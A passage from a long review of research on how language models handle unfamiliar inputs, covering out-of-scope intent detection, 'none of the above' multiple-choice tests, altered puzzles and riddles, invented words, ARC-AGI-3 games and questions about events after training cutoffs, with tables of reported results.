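| Deep Open Classification | 72.3 | 89.6 |
| Ellipsoids | 84.5 | 90.2 |

The softmax rule does badly when most requests are unknown, as the theory suggests. Much of the ellipsoid method's performance depends on its artificial unknowns. When the loss used only each intent's own requests to pull its boundary in, F1 fell to 37.4 with a quarter of the intents known. But the artificial unknowns are mixtures of known intents, which a real new request need not resemble.

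The best boundary size also depends on how common unknown requests are. Zou and colleagues tried simple spherical boundaries large enough to hold a chosen share of each intent's training requests. Boundaries holding 97.5% of the requests worked best when a quarter of the intents were known, while boundaries holding all of them worked best when half or three quarters were known. Developers would have to choose a size for a deployed system without knowing how many unknown requests will arrive. One option in *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) is to set the threshold so that a fixed share of known requests, say 95%, passes. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but the share of out-of-scope requests the system catches remains unknown until real ones arrive.

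### Language models against purpose-trained classifiers

Zou and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from Meta, on a dataset of bank customers' queries covering 77 intents, 19 of which were known. The prompt listed the 19 labels, included a warning that the query might match none of them, and provided a special label for that case.

| System, on the banking queries | F1 | Accuracy |
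|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, asked for a label | 38.0 | 23.6% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned on the known intents and asked for a label | 45.1 | 26.0% |
| The fine-tuned Llama 3's internal vectors, with ellipsoids | 73.8 | 83.7% |
| BERT's vectors, with ellipsoids | 77.8 | 85.8% |

About three quarters of the test queries were unknown. The untuned Llama 3 had an accuracy of 23.6%, so it rejected less than a third of the unknown queries even if all its correct answers were rejections. It forced the rest into known categories, although the prompt explicitly gave it the option to reject them. The unknown queries were hard to reject because they were also about banking. For example, a question about an exchange fee is close to the labels "exchange rate" and "exchange via app".

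The third row suggests that much of the necessary information was inside the fine-tuned model. Zou and colleagues attribute the weak rejection to fine-tuning only on known intents, which meant the special label was never the right answer during training. As in Laubrock's experiments on authorship, the answers reflected less information than a classifier could extract from the internal activity. However, the ellipsoid system was trained specifically to draw boundaries, while the prompted model had no such training.

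The figures from a second comparison do not support the conclusion that small classifiers do better, although they too seem to favour them. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) used dialogue from TV shows, with 30 intents. It trained five copies of BERT on ten examples per intent and rejected a line when the copies disagreed too much. The language models got only a prompt that listed the intents and defined an out-of-scope label. On that label, BERT had an F1 of 49, against 39 for Mixtral 8×7B, 35 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 21 for ChatGPT and 12 for Llama 3 70B. Humans scored 63.

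However, BERT labelled only 11% of the in-scope lines correctly, which suggests that it rejected most of them. The published accuracies for Llama 3 imply that more than a third of all the lines were out of scope. A system that rejected every line would therefore score at least 53, which is more than BERT and every language model scored, and only the humans clearly did better. So BERT rejected lines readily, while Llama 3 seldom did, and there is little sign that BERT could tell in-scope lines from out-of-scope ones.

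Castillo-López and colleagues also tried shortening the list of labels by keeping only the intents that BERT ranked as most likely, and they passed the uncertain cases to a language model. On 29 dialogues between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot, this raised DeepSeek-R1's out-of-scope F1 from 33 to 45 and Mixtral's from 13 to 41. A long list gives a model more labels that nearly fit. But on the TV dialogue, the shorter list made little difference for DeepSeek-R1 and slightly lowered Llama 3's score.

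A more recent model did much better. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the 150 CLINC150 labels and permission to answer "out of scope". They compared it with two classifiers trained on about 15,000 labelled requests, including some labelled out of scope. One was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and the other used simple word counts. Their recall and F1 figures are enough to work out false-alarm rates and sensitivity:

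| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct on in-scope requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 36% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 91% |
| RoBERTa | 58% | 0.2% | 3.0 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 3.5% | 2.9 | 89% |

Claude and RoBERTa have about the same sensitivity (the ability to tell out-of-scope requests from in-scope ones), although Claude's hit rate is much higher. If RoBERTa's threshold were loosened until its false-alarm rate matched Claude's, it would catch about 89% of the out-of-scope requests, assuming the standard signal-detection formulas hold. Rodrigues and Vas conclude instead that Claude is far better at detecting these requests, and they credit its world knowledge. Claude's result is impressive because it matched a trained classifier's sensitivity without any training examples.

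In another test from the same study, Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. RoBERTa scored 0% on requests from the second set because it had no way to output the new labels at any threshold. Claude was given the relevant list of intents each time and scored 94% on both sets. This supports the view that language models work from context and are not tied to a fixed set of classes, at least when they are given the new categories and the category names are familiar.

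### When the right answer is "none of the above"

Multiple-choice exams can also test whether models reject every option when none fits. The experimenter replaces the right option with "none of the above", which then becomes the right answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), this change reduced average accuracy from 63% to 28.5%.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same swap with the phrase "None of the other answers" on MMLU, a public benchmark of general knowledge, and on a private Spanish university-entrance exam. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made it in 100 medical exam questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that none of the remaining options was right.

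| Model | Questions | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | MMLU | 66% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MMLU | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | MMLU | 84% | 58% |
| o3-mini | MMLU | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | MMLU | 72% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Medical | 81% | 43% |
| o3-mini | Medical | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medical | 93% | 84% |

The models that write out their reasoning before answering, o3-mini and the two versions of DeepSeek-R1, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasoned through the questions would have kept its accuracy, so the drops suggest pattern matching. This is only partly convincing. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was avoiding the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this happens because the phrase is common in multiple-choice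 questions but is seldom the correct choice. A model could therefore reason well about the medicine and still be less likely to choose an option that is usually wrong. It would still be following a familiar pattern, but one found in exams rather than in diseases.

Newer models less often force items into categories that don't fit, but they still do it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and told models to answer "ABSTAIN" if none of the remaining options was correct. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 12% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 21%. GPT-4.1-nano, an older and much smaller model, did so 52% of the time.

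To separate force-fitting from ignorance, Kim and Jung also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs when the right option was present. When it was absent, Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a wrong option in 19% of these cases and GPT-5 in 10%. Both ran at low or medium reasoning effort, so more effort might reduce the errors.

Poor questions account for some of the apparent failures. In one, the right answer was the ratio 1:4, but another option was 15:60, which is the same ratio. After Kim and Jung removed 119 of the 1,237 questions because they had flaws like this or were mislabelled, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of wrong choices fell from 26% to 21%. Studies that screen their questions less carefully probably overstate how often models force-fit items.

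Mathematics may also be an unusually easy case, because a model can work out the exact answer and see that it isn't listed. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 47% of 340 questions from many subjects, compared with 14% of the mathematics questions. The two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options, so the comparison is rough. Still, categorising a news event is more like answering the questions from many subjects, where several options can seem nearly right.

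Kim and Jung did not offer "ABSTAIN" when the right option was present, so their main results include hit rates but no false-alarm rates. Two other 2026 studies measured both. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) used selection problems, some of which had no solution. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" in 61% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in only 3%. No model chose it when a solution existed. *DialToM* (2026) tested how well models predict the way conversations will develop. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose "none of the above" in 53% to 99% of cases where it was correct and in 0% to 11% of cases where it was wrong. The models in these studies were clearly not choosing "none of the above" at random or whenever they were confused. In the selection problems, they needed a great deal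 of evidence before they would choose it.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos and found that they were nearly as confident in their choices after the right answer was removed from the options. They gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose it between 18% and 30% of the time, depending on where the option appeared in the list. The steady confidence is unsurprising because the researchers calculated it with a softmax over the possible answers.

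Rejecting all the options doesn't prove understanding either. *RealFin* (2026) removed necessary information from finance questions and made "none of the above" the right answer. Several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, chose it more than 85% of the time, but their explanations supported the choice in only 8% to 30% of cases. Similarly, a model may say that an item fits no category without recognising what is unusual about it.

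### How much of the force-fitting comes from the prompt

Kim and Jung measured this directly by changing a single instruction. All versions described the scoring rule (4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining) and allowed abstention. The first asked the model only to maximise its expected score. The second added "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN", and the third "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". These are the shares of wrong choices on questions that each model had reliably answered before:

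| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none … is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 23% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 65% | 46% |

Telling the models that the list might contain no right answer removed between a third and 70% of the errors, so a good part of their force-fitting came from assuming that one of the options must be right. Telling them to abstain when unsure helped much less, perhaps because a model that makes this assumption doesn't treat these items as uncertain.

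Changing the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect. A right answer earned 4 points, so guessing raised the expected score if the chance of being right was above 11% with a half-point penalty, or above 33% with a 2-point penalty. A model that was calculating its expected score should have abstained more often under the larger penalty, but GPT-5-mini's error rate was 13% under both.

The wording of the catch-all option can also matter. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 arithmetic problems in which this option was always the correct answer. With five options, the model was right 32% of the time when the catch-all read "None of the above" and 17% when it read "Something else". With eleven options, the difference almost disappeared.

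Giving models an option to reject the available answers can also make them reject correct ones. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), three models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time when it was added as a third choice to true-or-false logic questions, and accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, so uncertainty can't fully explain the models' choice. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect. However, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) did find excessive rejection on multiple-choice questions. "None of the above" was correct 25% of the time, but reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and other models 30%. In their written working, the reasoning models often treated the exercise as a trick question. A high rate of correct rejections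 by these models could therefore come partly from expecting trick questions.

When no option is objectively right, an "other" label can bring out answers that a forced choice would hide. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) normally makes models choose from fixed responses to international crises. When the researchers reran some scenarios with "None of the above" and space for an alternative, models used it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 28 of 72 about other topics. Most of the alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Some were already on the list, as when models proposed de-escalation although "no escalation" was available. Anyone using an "other" label to look for new categories, for instance among reports of AI incidents, should expect many items that combine, qualify or duplicate existing ones.

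The remaining approach is to let the model answer in its own words. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) compared three prompts for items whose right label was missing: one listed "none-of-them" as an option, one mentioned it only in the instructions, and one gave no hint. Without a hint, a model could still object or propose its own label, but people had to read every response because a program could not reliably tell a reasonable new label from a bad one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* compared free answers with multiple choice on questions that the given information did not settle. The format made a significant difference in roughly half of the combinations of model and task, and the effect depended strongly on the task. Neither study had the model describe an item before seeing the labels, which would be a useful test because the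 description could not borrow the labels' wording.

### New to the list, but not to the model

The hidden classes in these experiments are almost never new to a language model. Llama 3's training text surely contained a great deal about both exchange fees and declined cards, whichever the experimenters left off the list. The benchmarks may also have been in the training text, as CLINC150 has been public since 2019. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found an average relative loss of 57% on the public benchmark and 50% on the private exam, and they take the difference as a sign that models had memorised some public answers. But the two tests also cover different subjects, which could explain a gap of this size.

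A model may reject a question about exchange fees because it has already learned a better label, "exchange fee", that is missing from the list. It would have no such label for a category that arose after its knowledge cutoff, so a good score on CLINC150 is weak evidence that it would detect one. Failures are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 picked wrong options on mathematics problems it had previously solved reliably, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors. A model can force-fit an item it understands simply because the question came with a list of options.

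## Altered problems and invented concepts: does the model notice the change?

The classification experiments gave models a list of options, which encouraged them to choose something familiar. Experiments with altered problems have no such list. The experimenter takes a puzzle that is common online, changes one detail so that the answer changes, and lets the model answer in its own words. A model that gives the original answer has treated the new problem as the old one. The unaltered puzzle serves as a control, because a model that treated every puzzle as altered would get the original wrong.

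### One altered puzzle in full

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with as few edits as possible. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

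The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, so their difference would be 0. Two of the starting counts would therefore have to be equal or differ by a multiple of 3, but the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

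The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one. After 15 such meetings, all 17 + 30 = 47 chameleons are maroon, so the answer is yes.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, answered yes by reusing the argument for the original puzzle. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones and divided by 3, which leaves a remainder that no meeting can change. The starting remainder was 0. Among the single-colour outcomes, only all maroon has the same remainder, so o1 concluded that this outcome was possible. But the matching remainder shows only that the old proof of impossibility fails, and o1 never described a series of meetings that would work.

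The answer still counted as correct, so scores based on final answers can miss some cases where a model treats an altered problem as the familiar one. Malek and colleagues therefore also read the solutions. Of o1's 97 solutions to altered puzzles, 38 contained material from the original puzzle. In 22 of them, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the wrong answer.

### How far the failure has shrunk

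In an early version of this design, Wu and colleagues in 2023 gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks under changed rules. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 42 in base nine, where the left-hand digit counts nines. The models did much worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. The prompts stated the new rules, so these tasks tested whether a model could apply a change, while altered puzzles also test whether it notices one. Sets of altered or deceptively easy problems followed in 2024. Malek and colleagues mention one by Williams and Huckle with 30 easy problems that models got wrong, 12 of them logic puzzles.

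The 97 altered puzzles show how much the failure had shrunk by 2025:

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

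The last four are reasoning models, and they all did better on the altered puzzles than the first three. Reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode and its score fell about as much as those of o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

A model might fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve the new problem. To check this, Malek and colleagues took 64 altered puzzles with short answers and rewrote them in new settings with the same logic. The chameleon puzzle, for example, became one about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. So the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors, as the theory predicts for a model that fits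 inputs to familiar cases. It can't have caused all of them, because o1 still missed 41% of the rewritten problems. For these 64 puzzles, o3 did no worse on the altered versions (75%) than on the originals (73%).

### Riddles with the trick removed

Newer models still fail badly when they answer quickly. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer is just that Monday follows Sunday. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six each.

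| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. However, Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to work out an answer. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore show what these models do by default under such a prompt, not the best they can do. Extended reasoning would probably raise these scores considerably, since the reasoning models did much better on the altered puzzles, but neither study tested a 2026 model with it.

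The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The researchers tested memory by giving the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. But remembering a riddle doesn't always lead a model to give the old answer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 86% of the altered riddles right.

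Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models fail to check whether a particular problem needs a trick. That seems right, even if looking for a trick is sensible because nearly every problem that looks like a riddle has one. An altered riddle contains everything the model needs to correct that expectation. A strong expectation can justify doubting a surprising news report, however, because the model can't see what happened.

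### Do people make the same slips?

People make slips of this kind. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although the story is about Noah. But in the riddle experiment, people made the opposite mistake, reading genuine riddles too literally.

Signal detection theory helps to interpret this difference. Count a trick answer to a genuine riddle as a hit, and a trick answer to an altered riddle as a false alarm:

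| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63% | 12% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Nine models, pooled | 83% | 50% | 0.9 | −0.5 |

People were somewhat better than models at telling the two kinds of riddle apart. The larger difference was in the threshold for assuming a trick, which was low for models and high for people. These figures are rough, partly because five of the genuine riddles have literal answers. Individual models also varied widely around the pooled figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave trick answers to about 98% of the genuine riddles and 3% of the altered ones, for a d′ of about 3.8, far higher than people's.

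The human baseline is also weak because most of the participants probably didn't know the riddles. They solved only half of the originals, and the researchers discarded the eight answers where someone knew the riddle. People can't be misled by an answer they don't remember. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart, and they might well make more of the models' mistakes. But that would only show that people make these mistakes too, and anyone who relies on a model to notice a changed detail would still have the same problem.

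### Impossible and merely improbable events

To recognise a real but strange event, a model must distinguish it from something that could not happen. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested this by comparing the probabilities that models assign to sentences. One set of sentences began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ended in five ways:

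| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

A model passes an item if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Models did well when the possible sentence was also typical, as with "doctor" against "stamp". The hardest comparison was between an unrelated but possible word, such as "guest", and a related but impossible one, such as "medication". Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time on this comparison, and larger models did no better. The Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, never rose above chance on it during training, although they improved on the other comparisons.

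Many new developments, like the guest in this example, are possible but described in words that have seldom appeared together. A system that screened reports by likelihood could rank a report of something impossible but familiar-sounding above a report of such a development.

Michaelov and colleagues deliberately tested models without post-training and measured probabilities rather than answers to questions, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would believe medication can discover a cure. People's automatic predictions show a similar bias. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people read about a visit to an art museum that involved "waiting in a long...". They predicted "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush", although neither word makes sense there. But when people rated the English sentences for plausibility, they rated the impossible ones lower than the possible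 ones. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is more like people's automatic predictions than their considered ratings.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that models contain better information than these probabilities suggest. It distinguishes four kinds of event, illustrated by chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). The inconceivable category also covers stamps that discover cures, which Michaelov and colleagues call impossible.

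Their method looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates two of these categories:

1. Give the model pairs of sentences, one from each category, and record its internal vector at the final full stop of each sentence.
2. Subtract the second vector from the first in each pair, and average the differences over all pairs. The result is the direction v.
3. For a new pair, multiply each sentence's vector r by v, entry by entry, and add up the results. The sentence with the higher total is assigned to the first category.

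Suppose the categories are "improbable" and "inconceivable", and v is (2, −1), although real vectors have thousands of entries. If the first sentence has the vector (3, 1) and the second has (1, 2), their totals are 6 − 1 = 5 and 2 − 2 = 0, so the method labels the first improbable and the second inconceivable.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested. It also did better on the difficult pairs, which came from the same human study as the English sentences of Michaelov and colleagues. In smaller models the results were mixed. So the larger models represent the difference between the strange and the nonsensical, but the probabilities they assign to sentences don't reliably reflect it. Lepori and colleagues also give preliminary evidence that pushing a model's activity along these directions changes the text it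 writes, though this doesn't show how much a model normally uses the information.

### Invented words

A model can't have memorised a word that a researcher has just made up. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) used invented words to test whether models can interpret a new word and whether they can follow the unstated restrictions on how people use words of its kind.

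Models have made good progress on the first. In one item, Jim rinses a "glempkit", corks it, lifts it by the rim and then sips it. A reader can infer that a glempkit is a container and that Jim drank its contents. Models had to choose between passages like this and odder-sounding ones that treat a substance as if it were a container. Two human annotators preferred passages like Jim's in 94% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did in 75%. Qwen3-32B, which the researchers scored by sentence probability instead, preferred them in 85%. Several smaller models scored close to chance.

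The second skill concerns a restriction on some English adjectives that begin with "a". People say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. In a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people extended this restriction to invented adjectives that they had never seen used. Bonial and colleagues gave models similar words, such as "asneld", which resembles "asleep", and "blelming", which does not. The table gives how often people and models put each kind of adjective before the noun:

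| | Familiar, like "asleep" | Familiar, other | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |

All three models follow the restriction for familiar words, but follow it little or not at all for invented ones. When asked directly which invented words belonged with "asleep", the models were right almost every time, yet they didn't apply the restriction to invented words unless someone brought it up.

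The comparison with people is imperfect because the human figures come from sentences that people produced themselves, while the models chose between two written versions. The test had only 40 items of each kind, so GPT-5.4's 10-point reversal amounts to four items. People also followed the restriction much less strictly with invented words than with familiar ones.

Bonial and colleagues suggest that models miss the restriction because text contains no record of the phrases that people avoid. A second experiment, on verbs, fits this explanation fairly well. English speakers say "Sarah sold her sister the document" but not "Sarah transported her sister the document", a restriction that may follow partly from what the verbs mean. With invented verbs, the gap between the two kinds of verb shrank from 22.5 to 12.5 points for GPT-5.4 and from 30 to 22.5 for GPT-4o-mini. For other models, the gap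 disappeared or was very small to begin with. All of them could identify the two kinds of verb perfectly when asked.

The gap between identifying a class and using it matters beyond grammar because many tests of novelty ask directly whether something is new. A model might correctly answer that an event came after its cutoff, or that a new drug belongs to no existing class, yet still write a summary in which the event is routine and the drug behaves like older ones. In that case, a direct question overstates how well the model will account for new facts when nobody asks about them. Prompting is also a limited remedy, because a developer can add questions only about changes that someone has foreseen, and the developments that most need noticing are those nobody thought to ask about. A good test would therefore give the model an ordinary task and check whether the new fact alters the result.

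Models may also fail to understand new concepts in combination. In *Dancing with Deer*, Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) tested models and people on invented expressions such as the one in the title. Both could generalise an expression's meaning after seeing it used once, but only people could reason about two such expressions together. The researchers attribute this difference to people's lifetime of experience beyond text. That explanation is tentative because the experiments were exploratory, and newer models might succeed.

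### Games with unknown rules

Interactive games test whether a model can abandon a familiar explanation once evidence contradicts it. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games built by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal by pressing keys and watching what happens. When Chollet (2026) introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

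Some of those early failures are the clearest cases of models forcing new problems into familiar patterns. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. The models repeatedly interpreted unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or other games from their training. In one run, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and used up its moves testing that idea.

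Success could also reinforce a wrong theory. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while acting on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes. Opus kept using a version of the wrong theory and never recovered.

Within months, the scores had changed completely:

| Model | When reported | Standard test program | Developer's own memory features |
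|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and the December scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The two score columns differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard program, it carries forward only the notes it writes. With the developer's features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

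Some of the early failures may therefore have been failures of memory rather than of recognition, since a model that can't recall why it rejected an explanation may easily return to it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game with both settings on. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

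Another remedy is to make a system test its guesses. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an entry called Retrodict has to show that a proposed rule explains everything recorded so far before it uses a move to act on that rule. Another entry, Tycho, can plan using a program that represents the game's rules and that it has tried to falsify. It scored 100% on the public games in July. The public games are easier to prepare for than the unpublished ones used for the scores in the table.

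Human players no longer have an advantage here. With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of moves among those who finished each level. The baseline overstates how well people did because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

The best models of late 2026 can learn unfamiliar rules and drop a bad analogy, at least in games like these. Recognising a new development in the world is harder, partly because nothing in a stream of routine reports signals that there are new rules to work out. The games also respond to every move, so a model with a wrong theory soon gets evidence against it, while a model that misclassifies a news event may never be corrected. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.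 According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

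## Questions about events after the cutoff: refusal, invention, dismissal and acceptance

News from after a model's cutoff is a more direct test than a game or an altered puzzle, because the model can't have learned the answer in training. The model can decline to answer, invent something, reject a true report or accept a false one. Its response depends heavily on how the question is posed. GPT-5.1, for example, rejected most of the genuine items in one experiment and accepted nearly all the false ones in another.

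### Questions with no source

The simplest test is to ask a model about a recent event without giving it any other information. Pęzik and colleagues, whose news questions revealed Claude Sonnet 4's two drops in accuracy, told every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. On events after the last drop in its scores, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, xAI's Grok-4 declined 77%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%. GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two thirds of the questions but averaged 0.19 out of 2, so it must have invented most of its answers.

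Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models invent more. In their example, Google's Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter version declined 46% of post-cutoff questions and the 4-billion-parameter version declined 13%. A small model stores fewer facts, and it may also have less information about which facts it lacks. But the smaller Gemma declined only 0.4% of questions about events before its cutoff, and its answers to those were also mostly wrong, so it invented answers about both periods. Size predicts little among the other models, since Ministral 8B declined 92% of post-cutoff questions and Llama 3.1 8B declined 81%. Post-training seems to matter more. A version of Mistral Small 3.2 with further training kept answering questions about events after its cutoff, and 81% of its answers scored zero. The original model, of the same size, attempted only 15 answers about 2025.

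Many models have more than one drop in accuracy, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to separate phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop in the second half of February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine developers ended a phase of training in the same two weeks. The more likely cause is something the models share, such as thinner coverage of later months in public collections of web text, or something in the test, such as harder questions from that date on. People also keep writing about an event for years, so any collection of text will have thin coverage of the months just before it was compiled. Whatever the cause, a model's knowledge declines over a period, and it can include partial information about an event.

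Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, found a similar pattern with 17,370 English questions. They took notable events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and the world, and a language model wrote questions from the news articles cited there. The accuracy of nine models stayed roughly level for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for events from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more often for these later events, although the prompt didn't mention refusing. GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points overall but by only 2 points on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from more recent training text.

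Accuracy depended on where an event happened as well as when. Even for events before 2023, models scored at least 20 points lower on nine of the countries than on the United States, with a largest gap of 40 points. A model may fail to recall an event because it happened last month, or because it happened years ago in a country that its training text barely covers. Failure to recall an event is therefore weak evidence that it is new, and even weaker evidence that it didn't happen.

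Nearly all these questions concern new instances, such as a date or the name of a winner. They can still lead to a false dismissal, because a question sometimes contains news itself. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking when the boxer George Foreman died. He died on 21 March 2025, but a model with an earlier cutoff may answer that he is still alive, much as consumer chatbots have denied other real news.

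### Genuine papers that models called fabricated

False dismissals were far more common when the task was to detect fabrications. Some scientific conferences now screen submissions for references that language models have made up, and language models can do the screening. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well they do it. Each model saw one reference at a time, with details such as the authors, title, venue and year, and had to label it valid, hallucinated or uncertain.

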